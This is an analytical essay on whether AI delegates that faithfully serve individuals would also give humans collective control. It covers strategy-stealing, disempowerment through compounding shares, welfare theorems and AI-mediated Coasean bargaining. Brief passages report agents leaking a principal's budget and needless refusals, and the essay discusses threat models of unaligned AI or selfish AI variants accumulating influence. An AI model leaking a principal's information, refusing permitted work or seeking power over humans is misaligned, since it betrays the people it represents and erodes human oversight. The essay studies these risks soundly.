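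One clear case of a misaligned group whose agents are each aligned in their roles would prove that aligning individual agents doesn't always align the group. Shen and colleagues come close, but they tested single agents on the whole problem rather than in the narrow jobs that team members had. A flaw in Opus 4.1 that appears in narrow jobs could therefore explain their result.

Researchers also cannot assume that today's AI agents are loyal to the people they represent. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget while negotiating a rental. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested whether 13 leading models stay loyal to a principal when other people push back, and found that the attempted remedies involved a trade-off between leaks and needless refusals.

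A direct test of the gap between individual and collective control would therefore begin by screening AI delegates for loyalty. Each member of a group of paid volunteers could then run a business in a simulated town where all the businesses affect one lake. Every volunteer would have private goals and a stake in the lake's condition. Some groups would act without AI, and others would have delegates that couldn't communicate, delegates that could make deals, or delegates plus a binding vote among the volunteers.

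To measure individual control, the experimenters would change a volunteer's private goal at random times and check whether the delegate achieved the new one. To measure collective control, they would change what most of the group wanted from the lake, also at random times, and record whether the lake changed to match, how quickly, and whether the group could later reverse course. The random timing would distinguish between people controlling the lake and its condition merely happening to suit them. Halfway through, the experimenters could also make the volunteers' work worthless to the town and see whether they kept their influence.

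If faithful AI is largely enough to give people collective control, groups whose delegates can make deals should control what happens to the lake about as well as groups that vote. If collective control needs its own mechanisms, volunteers with delegates should nearly always reach their private goals, but what happens to the lake should match their wishes only when they can vote. The experimenters would have to repeat the test with groups of four, forty and four hundred, because deals that are easy for four delegates to make may be impossible for four hundred.

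## Whether each group keeps its share of influence

When AI can do all the paid work, most people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. They could still keep their influence if they own property and have faithful AI to look after it. The bridge premise of lasting influence requires this to hold for people across society. The best-known argument for this premise starts from a harsher situation than the stipulated case, because one of the parties is an AI that serves nobody.

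### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, takes up an argument by Jessica Taylor:

1. An unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%.
2. The humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each.
3. Each group gains influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, if necessary by copying its strategy.
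4. All 100 parties are then in the same position, so each should expect to end up with the same amount of influence.
5. The 99 human groups together should therefore end up with 99% of it.

The groups don't have to cooperate with one another, which makes the argument attractive to anyone who doubts that they would.

Taylor proves a precise version in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a *unit-sum game*, each of $n$ players picks an action and gets a share $s_i \geq 0$ of a prize, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if players who trade places also trade shares. In a symmetric game, a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for some whole number $k$ above 1, can secure an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$ if it knows how the others choose their actions.

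To see why, suppose there are 1,000 players and 10 of them form the minority. The other 990 split into 99 teams of 10, and each team picks its actions with the same probabilities as the minority, independently of the other teams. Nothing in the rules distinguishes any team from the minority, so each of the 100 groups can expect 1%.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. If 60 players face 40, the 60 can make only one full copy of the other side, with 20 players left over, so the theorem guarantees them only half of the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that no better general guarantee is possible, since in some games a coalition of almost two-thirds can't get more than half.

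The theorem's guarantee applies to large majorities, but a small group could still lose nearly everything. In one of Taylor's games, the players who choose the most popular action split the prize. If there are 1,000 actions and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, everyone else combined can expect at most 0.1% of the prize.

Copying is also harder outside a game. A country without rivers, for example, can't get rich by copying another country's dams. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as location, so a group would have to copy a rival's method of adapting to circumstances, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

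Christiano generalizes the third step into the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of about the same size has an analogous strategy that would gain it a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it. Owning land gives flexible influence because the owner can farm it, build on it or sell it, whereas spending everything on a cathedral shapes the future in one particular way. Christiano cares about flexibility because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

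The name comes from game theory, where John Nash used a strategy-stealing argument in the 1940s to prove that the first player can always win at Hex, a board game that has no ties and in which an extra piece never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first could place a piece anywhere, pretend it wasn't there and follow the second player's method. Both would then win, which is impossible. Christiano's version is looser because many parties act at once and end up dividing influence among themselves.

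The assumption is most plausible for making money. An AI that serves people can copy the investments of one that doesn't and pay the profits to those people. The argument also applies if the 1% belongs to people rather than a machine. In the stipulated case, we can replace the unaligned AI with a ruthless company whose AI faithfully helps it gain power, and ask whether everyone else can keep up.

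### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, which we can group by cause:

| Cause | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|
| Agents that don't serve people | AI is misaligned; institutions pursue agendas of their own |
| People are easy to harm or mislead | Rivals threaten human lives; rivals manipulate what people want |
| Values change | Later generations want different things; some values spread more easily by persuasion |
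| Some parties bargain or gamble better | Threats that a majority can't copy; recklessness; easier coordination among parties with simple values |
| People want other things too | They spend resources on the present |
| Unclear | Simulated civilizations might matter in strange ways |

Christiano thinks misaligned AI is the most important of these, but the stipulated case rules it out. Threats to human lives also matter less in that case, because a rival group of humans is fragile too, but most of the others still apply.

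A group could also lose influence through persuasion. If an AI pursues whatever its principal wants, a rival can redirect it by persuading the principal, without attacking the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would want to live like that. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that people might convert more readily to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to something subtler. People with subtler values couldn't copy a method of persuasion that depends on the values being simple.

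Threats are another problem. Suppose 99% of agents want X and 1% want Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority would gain little from a matching threat, since it already has nearly everything. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, but can imagine it being very serious. A reckless faction with a faithful AI could make such a threat, just as a rogue AI could.

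The assumption can also fail without anyone threatening or deceiving anyone, because people care about more than the distant future. If the unaligned AI spends all of its 1% on long-run influence and humans spend a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1 \times 99} = \frac{1}{10.9} \approx 9.2\%.$$

Humans still have about 91%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority might even recover by taxing savers. The loss happens only once if people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund and never touch it, which keeps the AI's share at 9.2%. But if they keep consuming nine-tenths of whatever they have left, while the AI saves everything and earns the same return, its share rises to 50% in the second round and 91% in the third.

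A faithful AI could warn its principal about this, but the principal may not listen. In a discussion of the essay with Christiano, Wei Dai objects that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do much worse than an ideal strategist, especially when rivals can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replies that instead of giving narrow orders, such as to start a car company, people can ask for money and continued control over it, or simply for flexible influence, and leave the methods to the AI. That helps people who want influence enough to ask for it. In an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI that satisfies people's preferences would supply wisdom they lack, since many prefer not to question their beliefs or disturb the status quo.

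Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while thinking about how it might fail. The 23 readers who gave estimates on the essay's web page were more doubtful. Their median probability that it is a good enough approximation was 28%, though they were hardly a representative sample.

### Values that are expensive to hold

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that good values might lose out even if researchers solved alignment completely. He separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard don't do the guarding, but the guard's work serves what the parents care about. Human values could likewise direct an economy in which no human works. Carlsmith worries about how those values would fare against other values backed by equally good AI.

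Many kinds of values would let a group keep its share of influence. A utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happiness and an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips would compete for resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally used them. But some agents might value growth and consumption for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like". On reaching a galaxy, such agents might burn all of it to get to the next one slightly sooner. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker wouldn't do that, because both want something left to use.

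The same thing can happen between two farmers with equally good AI. One loves hedgerows full of birds, and the other wants more land. The second ploughs up his hedges and uses the extra income to buy more land. The first could do the same and replant later, but she couldn't bring back a species that had died out, so her goal is harder to postpone than his.

Carlsmith distinguishes competition with locusts from an arms race in which both sides would rather have fewer weapons and so have something to agree on. Locusts like the race itself, so no agreement would make them better off. He also mentions more ordinary handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, protecting frail human bodies and taking time to reflect before acting.

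It is hard to tell how large the disadvantage would be. One commenter thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith adds that even a world of locusts might contain some good, since its inhabitants would need intelligence and might be conscious. He still thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, and worries that the restraint could become tyrannical or halt progress.

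*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a related pressure with an evolutionary model in which some AI variants leave humans a share of resources $x_a$ and others keep that share for their own goals. A population of the generous variants is stable if and only if the expected sanction for keeping everything is at least $x_a$. If the share is 5%, a 10% chance of losing half their resources would be just enough. The selfish variants aren't faithful AI, but a company whose owners reinvest everything could have a similar advantage over one whose owners spend some of the profits on themselves. Stability is a strict test, though, because a population fails it even if the selfish variants would need centuries to take over.

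The model also casts doubt on the idea of dividing humanity into 99 groups. If an AI needs something that several identical human groups can supply, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, because the AI can turn to another supplier. A single supplier could presumably have asked for much more. Division can therefore greatly weaken the groups' position when they bargain with a rival, even though it does no harm when they only copy one.

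### Companies and states have AI too

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, considers a world where everyone has a personal AI loyal to them. As an illustration, he supposes that individuals hold 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. Personal AI would strengthen individuals, but he finds it strange to expect that every citizen would have AI serving them while the leading AI companies and the US government would not. These organizations could also buy far more computing power than individuals could.

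Anyone who sues a large company today will probably face better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outsmart them. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to the best model running on as much computing power as a company can afford. He also thinks AI removes an old weakness of companies, which have lost information and time because they had to spread their thinking across many people. A company's AI systems can share everything they know and pursue one strategy, while the representatives of a million individuals have to reconcile a million sets of goals.

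This could disempower individuals relative to corporations and states. Suppose individuals start with 60% of all resources, and their resources grow by half every decade while those of corporations and states double. After fifty years, individuals would have more than seven times as much as before, but their share would have fallen to 26%. Even if individuals could copy everything that corporations and states do, Taylor's theorem would guarantee a 60% majority only a half share against a united bloc.

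Some evidence suggests that people represented by stronger models get better deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was only $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

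The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The gaps might be larger in a hostile market than among colleagues selling things they no longer wanted, but they might be smaller if people could step in or switch models, which these employees couldn't do. Losing a few dollars on a bicycle also need not lead to a lasting loss of influence.

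Kulveit concedes that the outcome is unclear without a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargains. He still wants people to have AI representatives, because otherwise only corporations and states would have good ones. But he thinks people also need a state "aligned with empowering its citizens".

One objection to his 60/20/20 split is that people own and run the corporations. Christiano grants that a company of 10,000 people might be much smarter than any one of them, but says it mostly uses its influence to earn money for its employees and shareholders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that if AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans, so the human share needn't fall. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, expects shareholders and board members to vote out of self-interest against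 any arrangement that would disempower them. They can do this without making a deal with their rivals.

This makes it hard to see how every human could lose influence while AI stays faithful. Kulveit and colleagues respond in the discussion that even chief executives and prime ministers partly serve the institutions they lead, which reward them with money and status. That seems true of many leaders today, but one who can see the danger and has a capable adviser might behave differently.

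The larger difficulty is that most people don't own much. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself predicts that only a small fraction of humans will have significant income from capital and that economic power will become much more concentrated. Someone who lives on wages and owns nothing could lose all their income while humans as a whole still received 100% of all income. Ownership therefore supports the premise of lasting influence only if many people own capital, or if governments tax the owners and pass the money on.

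### Keeping a share of a bad future

Even if these problems can be solved and every group keeps its share, the result could still be a future that all of them would reject, because shares are relative. In the review game, each of the hundred firms can have 1% of the industry both before and after they all drop review, yet every firm ends up worse off. Anna and Ben likewise keep their equal influence over the lamp while they sit in the dark.

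If a group has a share $s_i$ of a future worth $V$, it gets $s_i V$. A group with 99% of something worth 10 has less than a group with a quarter of something worth 50. Strategy-stealing protects $s_i$. The unit-sum game leaves out $V$ altogether, since the shares add up to one whether the players are dividing a garden or a car park. (In reality the groups would also disagree about what $V$ is, which makes matters worse.)

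Greenblatt's position shows how little collective control humans could have even if each group kept its share of power. He expects some races to the bottom and accepts that they might destroy most of the biosphere, although humans would survive. He argues that humans would still keep control through their AI representatives. They might keep their share of power, but if nearly all of them had wanted to preserve the forests and sea life, they would not have controlled what happened to their planet.

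Christiano concentrates on shares because he thinks that, extinction aside, what is possible in the long run depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. He also expects groups to approach efficient outcomes eventually, meaning ones that no change would improve for everybody, though he admits that bargaining could fail. A wasted century hardly matters on that timescale, but it does matter to people who want to steer the society they live in, because they won't live that long.

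He also points out that humans don't have to rely on copying, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This would protect the future as well as the majority's share of it. But each of the 99 groups can copy a rival on its own, while stopping the rival may require them to act together. Suppose each group will lose 1 unit of resources to a rival's project, and stopping the project takes 30 units. Stopping it would save the groups 99 units in total, but no group will spend 30 to save 1, and each would like the others to do it.

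Taylor's results differ in the same way. The teams that copy a minority act independently, while the majority that takes almost all of the prize has to agree on one choice. Taylor doubts that a large coalition could easily keep that choice secret, because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

In Byrnes's example, if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half think that's stupid, the race continues. People who take good investment advice can protect their wealth whatever their neighbours do, but a treaty may need nearly everyone to take part. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, leaves open whether smarter parties cooperate better.

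Majorities stop minorities every day. A town, for example, can lock up an arsonist without every household guarding its own street, because it has police, courts and taxes to pay for them. Where such institutions exist and answer to the public, Christiano's remark is a good reason for optimism. But these institutions are themselves a means of collective control, and giving each household a faithful AI doesn't by itself create them.

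## When individual choices serve everyone: the welfare theorems

Markets often give people what they want without anyone deciding for the group, as when competing bakers supply a city with cheap bread. Adam Smith wrote of an "invisible hand" that leads people to promote the public interest while they pursue their own. Stiglitz (1991) writes in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* that Smith used the phrase only once in *The Wealth of Nations*, but that economists have spent much of the time since working out when the idea is true.

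Their most precise answer is a pair of theorems, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into modern form in the 1950s. These theorems are probably the best general argument that faithful AI could be enough. They describe well-informed people who always choose what suits them best, and a person with a faithful AI comes closer to that description than most people do today.

### The first theorem and its proof

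In a *competitive equilibrium*, everyone buys what they like best among the things they can afford, firms maximize their profits, and supply equals demand for every good. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no possible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The *first welfare theorem* is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, under these conditions:

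- **Complete markets.** People can trade everything they care about, including goods for delivery in the future or only in certain circumstances.
- **Price-taking.** No buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices.
- **No externalities.** Nobody's choices affect others in ways that prices leave out.
- **Adequate information.** People know the quality of what they buy and sell.

There is also a mild technical condition, that people could always be made a little happier by having slightly more of something.

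The proof is by contradiction. Let $p$ be the list of equilibrium prices and $x_i$ the goods that person $i$ ends up with, so that $p \cdot x_i$ is what those goods cost. Suppose some other possible arrangement, which gives each person $x_i'$, makes one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains can't have been able to afford the new goods, or they would already have bought them. For everyone else, the new goods must cost at least as much as the old ones, because otherwise they could have bought them and used the change to get something even better. Adding up over all people gives

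$$\sum_i p \cdot x_i' > \sum_i p \cdot x_i.$$

So the new arrangement is worth more in total at the equilibrium prices. But profit-maximizing firms already produce the most valuable output possible at those prices, so the new arrangement is impossible.

The proof uses each condition. If a factory's smoke harms Anna, less smoke would make her better off without her buying anything more expensive, so the first step fails. A monopolist holds back output to keep its price high, so the last step fails.

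The proof doesn't require people to be generous, to know what others want, or to agree. Two customers of a bakery can buy different loaves, whereas the voting blocs in the power-grid example had to share one policy.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theorem to an economy where AI delegates choose for people. Let $D$ be the difference between what a delegate tries to maximize and its principal's actual welfare. Under some regularity conditions, the principal loses at most twice the largest absolute value of $D$. For a perfectly faithful AI, $D$ is zero, so the theorem still holds under delegation if its other conditions are met. This supports the view that faithful AI would close most of the gap.

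### Closer to the conditions, or further away

Faithful AI should help most with information. Hadfield and Koh (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025) expect AI systems to research products and check prices for their principals, which moves the economy "toward the Arrow-Debreu world". But sellers have faithful AI too, and a dishonest seller's AI can produce convincing certificates for a fake. Perrier describes a market where buyers can't tell authentic goods from fraudulent ones, so both sell at the same price. The outcome would depend on whether checking goods still takes fewer resources than faking them.

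AI could also make markets more complete by writing contracts that are now too intricate to be worth anyone's time, such as insurance for one of a farmer's fields against a single late frost.

AI could strengthen or weaken price-taking. Shoppers who can search everywhere force sellers to compete, but pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of this from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. They also think AI may remove some limits on the size of firms, partly because managers wouldn't have to check that AI agents are working. In one model they discuss, falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few giants, each active in many industries. This is only a model, but faithful AI wouldn't prevent such an outcome, since it would make a monopolist more effective too.

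AI may also create new externalities. Perrier calls it an *autonomy externality* when someone changes another person's beliefs or wants through a channel that nobody prices or regulates. A company might sell a cheap product to satisfied customers, but only because its AI first persuaded them to want it. Firms that use copies of the same AI may also make the same mistakes at the same time, so the mistakes don't cancel out. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the 2010 flash crash, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

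### Why real markets fall short

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that market failures are closer to the norm than the exception. Economists had previously treated them as isolated cases, such as a smoky factory or a monopoly.

It would be unfair to compare real markets with an all-knowing planner. A weaker standard is *constrained Pareto efficiency*, which an economy meets if a government facing the same gaps in information and markets couldn't make everyone better off. Economies with imperfect information and incomplete markets ("for practical purposes, all economies") generally fail even this test.

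One of their examples is drunk driving. Drivers with insurance don't bear the full cost of accidents, so they take too little care. A very small tax on alcohol leads people to give up only drinks that were barely worth the price, so they lose almost nothing, but every accident it prevents is a substantial gain. The government should therefore introduce the tax and raise it until the loss from a further increase equals the gain from fewer accidents.

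In general, let $t$ be a tax on some good, $x$ the amount people buy, and $R$ the revenue left over once the government has compensated everyone for the tax's effects. Then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = t\,\frac{dx}{dt} + (\Pi - B).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the change in firms' profits from side effects such as accidents, and $B$ is the extra money households need because of them. With no tax, $t = 0$ and the first term disappears. Unless $\Pi$ and $B$ are equal, a small tax or subsidy leaves money over after everyone has been compensated, so the original market outcome was inefficient.

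Critics reply that the inefficiency may be small. Stiglitz admits that nobody can be sure, but points to models in which even tiny search costs let sellers charge monopoly prices. Other critics say private firms could do anything a government can. Stiglitz answers that a government can tax all cigarette sales, while an insurer that sold its customers cigarettes at a marked-up price couldn't stop them from buying cheaper ones elsewhere.

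According to Stiglitz, the insurance market would be efficient if insurers could see everything their customers buy. AI could make such monitoring cheap, but an AI faithful to a driver wouldn't report the driver's drinking without permission. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier takes the 1986 result as a challenge and suggests that AI agents could put a price on externalities by bargaining with each other at low transaction costs.

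The result shows that an improvement exists, not that a real government would find or adopt it. Stiglitz also gives a reason to prefer decentralized decisions that doesn't depend on the welfare theorems: an incompetent person at the centre can ruin everything, so spreading decisions out reduces risk, as a diversified portfolio does.

### Efficient, but for whom?

Even if AI solved all these problems and every condition of the first theorem held, the outcome could be terrible for most people, because Pareto efficiency is compatible with any distribution of wealth. If one person owns everything and wants to keep it, nobody else can gain without that person losing.

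Efficiency doesn't require that people trade freely. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) replace trade with force. The strongest person takes whatever they like best, up to a limit on how much they can consume, then the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Under standard assumptions, the result is Pareto efficient. Even if the weakest person had an AI that faithfully found the best option available to them, their options would still depend entirely on what the others left.

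People can also starve in an efficient market. Standard versions of the theory avoid this by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, drop that assumption. In their example, growing food takes land and labour, and some farmers own no land. If there are too many workers for the land, supply and demand would balance with everyone alive only at a wage of zero, which the landless can't live on. In equilibrium, some of them starve, although there is enough land to feed everyone. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because saving them would mean taking something from somebody else.

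AI could have a similar effect on the value of work. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, ten own all the machines and land. At first, everyone earns a wage of 6, and the owners share another 400 in profits and rents. Then AI triples the town's output and can do every job so cheaply that nobody will pay for human labour.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Income of each owner | 46 | 300 |
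| Income of each of the other 90 | 6 | 0 |
| Share of spending by the 90 | 54% | 0% |

Assuming everyone spends all their income, the 90 used to determine more than half of what the town produced, but now they determine none of it. Firms respond only to the owners, who might prefer a golf course to the wheat fields that fed everyone else. If the owners care only about their own consumption, this outcome is Pareto efficient.

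If the 90 sent their faithful AI systems out to work but ran them on rented computers, competition between the systems would push their earnings down to roughly the rent. To live off their systems' work, the 90 would need to own the computers as well.

This example does not depend on a market failure. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) treats externalities as central to the difference between aligning AI with its operator and aligning it with society. Externalities explain the smoky factory, but pricing every externality in the town would still leave the 90 with no income and no influence over what the town produces.

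### Redistribution and who decides on it

The obvious reply is that the town should share its wealth, and the *second welfare theorem* supports this. Under some further conditions (roughly, that people like variety and that large factories are no more efficient than small ones), markets can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. People who dislike a market's outcome therefore don't need to abolish the market.

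Suppose the town takes half of the owners' income and pays everyone an equal dividend of 15. Each of the 90 then has two and a half times their old wage, and together they account for 45% of spending. Giving them shares in the machines could have a similar effect. Retirees already live on pensions and investments without anyone needing their labour. In Coles and Hammond's example, redistributing land lets everyone survive whenever that is physically possible. An equal payment to everyone, funded by an income tax, does the same, but food subsidies don't help.

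The theorem requires *lump-sum* transfers, whose size doesn't depend on anything people can change. Stiglitz objects that governments don't know enough to set these transfers fairly. Governments tax things like income instead, and people change their behaviour to pay less. AI might reduce this problem, since a tax can't discourage work that nobody would pay for anyway. But a tax could still discourage owners from building machines, or lead them to move the machines elsewhere.

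Keeping the dividend going is a harder problem, because a government that no longer depends on taxing people's work has less reason to look after them. *Position* (2026) therefore calls for a tax on AI before governments reach that point. It compares governments that live on AI revenue to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims most citizens live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services. Those two countries are better evidence that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say.

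*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. If that is right, the 90, who outnumber the owners nine to one, can vote for the dividend every year. This is a good answer, but it relies on collective control through elections that still work and a government that obeys the results.

### No market for the future of society

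Even a secure dividend would give the 90 only certain kinds of influence. They could pay firms to supply bread, films and houses, but they couldn't buy a society that still lets people take decisions back from AI fifty years from now.

There is no market for society's course partly because many of the people it affects aren't born yet and can't make offers today. Investors represent them to some extent, for example by leaving a forest standing because they expect future buyers to pay for the timber. But this works only for things that someone can own now and sell later, which excludes a society's ability to change course.

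The other reason is that people can't each buy their own portion. If Anna wants courts to hand decisions to AI slowly and Ben wants them to do it quickly, they can't both get their way in the same country. In Perrier's version of the theorem, institutions affect everyone's welfare but aren't part of anyone's private budget, and the proof compares only outcomes that have the same institutions. So the economy could be efficient under its current institutions even if everyone would be better off with different ones. Stiglitz points out that the standard model also takes technological change as given, so the theorem can't show that competing firms will develop AI in the direction people would choose.

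In theory, economists can price something that everyone shares by giving each person a personal price, set so that they all choose the same amount. But everyone lives with the result whether they paid or not, so, as with other public goods, people would have a reason to understate how much they care, and a faithful AI might help them do so.

Even if everyone were honest, the outcome of such a market would depend on how much money each side could offer, not how many people it had. Without the dividend, the 90 could offer nothing for the future they wanted. With it, they could offer 1,350 together, but the ten owners could still outbid them with 1,650.

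## Bargaining between AI agents as a route to collective outcomes

When a harm has no market price, the people involved can still make a deal about it. A café can pay its neighbour to put up with late music, and a hundred firms can sign a contract to keep their human reviewers. If AI agents that faithfully represented people could negotiate such deals with very little effort or expense, people might settle their conflicts one by one, without anyone deciding for the whole group.

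### Coase and the price of smoke

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic argument for private deals in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose smoke from a factory costs a nearby laundry 60 a year, and a filter would cost the factory 40 a year. The factory will fit the filter whether or not it has a right to emit smoke. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the filter costs the factory less than the 60 or more the laundry would want for putting up with the smoke. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry can pay it 50 to fit the filter, and each ends up 10 better off.

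If the filter cost 80, the factory would keep emitting smoke either way, since it could pay the laundry 70 for permission if it needed to. The starting rights determine who pays, but they don't affect whether the smoke continues. The same reasoning applies to the stray cattle that destroy a neighbour's crops in *The Problem of Social Cost*.

In practice such deals often fail because of *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the other parties and of negotiating and enforcing the deal. The filter that costs 40 saves the two businesses 20 a year overall. If the factory has the right to emit smoke and a deal would cost 25 a year in legal fees, the smoke continues because the fees exceed the saving.

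Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give a modern version of the Coase theorem, in which voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and perfectly enforced, everyone has complete information, and negotiation costs nothing. They add that economists rarely state the theorem formally and have never proved it in full generality. McKelvey and Page (1999) see a dilemma, because a formally correct theorem needs assumptions too strict for it to be much use in policy, while more realistic assumptions change its conclusion.

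AI could bring the world much closer to free negotiation. It is less clear what it would do for the other two conditions.

### Krier's proposal

Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote his 2025 essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail and can negotiate instantly with millions of others. If your child has asthma, your agent asks diesel trucks for a high fee to enter your street. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents drop their fees.

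Agents could help settle other conflicts the same way. When Krier's former neighbourhood in London closed its roads to cars at certain times, taxi drivers and local merchants were annoyed. With agents, a taxi driver could pay to drive through. A health insurer could offer a discount to customers who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary food, so the government wouldn't need to tax everyone's soft drinks. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

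A deal that needs everyone's consent encourages *holdouts*, people who refuse a fair price in the hope of a huge one. Krier's example is a developer who wants to build something ugly and needs every nearby homeowner to agree. He suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. People who keep naming very high prices could lose voting weight or have to regularly pay a percentage of the price they name. Those who block a project could have to compensate everyone who loses out as a result, such as people who face higher rents.

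A club member whose demand sets the common price can gain by exaggerating it, although Krier says exaggeration gains members nothing because everyone receives the same price. Suppose nine homeowners would accept 10 each, the tenth would accept 30, and the developer is willing to pay 500 in total. The lowest common price that all ten would accept is 30. If the tenth claims to need 45, the price rises to 45 and the deal still goes through, because the total of 450 is within the developer's limit.

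The other two remedies would put more pressure on holdouts, but they are compulsory, so someone must have the authority to enforce them. A homeowner would have to pay a percentage of her claimed price even if she never agreed to do so and honestly values her view that highly.

Krier himself sets out several limits:

- People must first decide who holds which rights. He calls this a collective choice and would leave changes to democratic politics.
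- Wealth affects bargains. A poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, so Krier suggests public funding for agents and, for some community decisions, equal votes regardless of wealth.
- Courts have to enforce the deals.
- Constant renegotiation of basic property rights would scare off investors, so some rules should stay fixed.
- Nobody can bargain with a terrorist who intends to release a pathogen. The state has to prohibit risks like this.

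He therefore wants a leaner state that guarantees the framework for bargaining. His proposal only partly challenges the need for collective mechanisms. The agents would take over many small decisions, but people would still need elections, laws and courts to decide what the agents may bargain about.

### Cheaper deals and crowded channels

Transaction costs are mostly the cost of human work. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, all of which AI agents could do very cheaply. Agents can also be more patient than people. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027, while carrying on many other negotiations.

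Agents could also make better market designs practical. Economists have long known procedures for matching workers to jobs so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Under these procedures, participants have to rank their options, which is exhausting when there are thousands. An agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its principal likes.

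But easier communication also creates problems. If every job seeker can send a thousand tailored applications with almost no effort, employers get too many to read and find it harder to choose well. Each application slightly worsens this congestion for everyone else, which is a new externality. Employers also lose a useful signal, because a carefully written letter used to show that the applicant really wanted the job.

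Shahidi and colleagues also expect some sellers to respond to clever shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences for the same goods largely survived the arrival of the internet, which many economists had predicted would eliminate them. Another danger is that one person could pretend to be many. In Krier's scheme, someone posing as 500 residents could collect 500 clean-air fees.

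Websites can remedy some of these problems by charging for each post or checking that every account belongs to a different person. The network company Cloudflare already lets site owners charge AI agents for visits. Shahidi and colleagues say the overall effect on people's welfare is an empirical question.

A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog points to another bottleneck. A supplier may not find it worth the computing power to bargain with each customer, even if it sometimes loses a coalition of customers to a competitor. The reader suggests fairly large intermediary institutions as one solution.

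### When each side hides its price

Even if negotiating took no time, effort or money and courts enforced every deal, people would still know things about themselves that others don't, and they could benefit from hiding them.

A café wants to play music late into the evening, but its neighbour has a right to quiet. The music is worth $v$ to the café, and the neighbour would need at least $c$ in compensation for the lost sleep. Each knows only their own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A deal could make both better off whenever $v$ is greater than $c$. But the café has a reason to understate $v$ so that it pays less, and the neighbour has a reason to overstate $c$ to get more. If $v$ is 60 and $c$ is 50, the café might refuse to go above 45 while the neighbour holds out for 65. They would then miss a deal worth a combined 10 to them.

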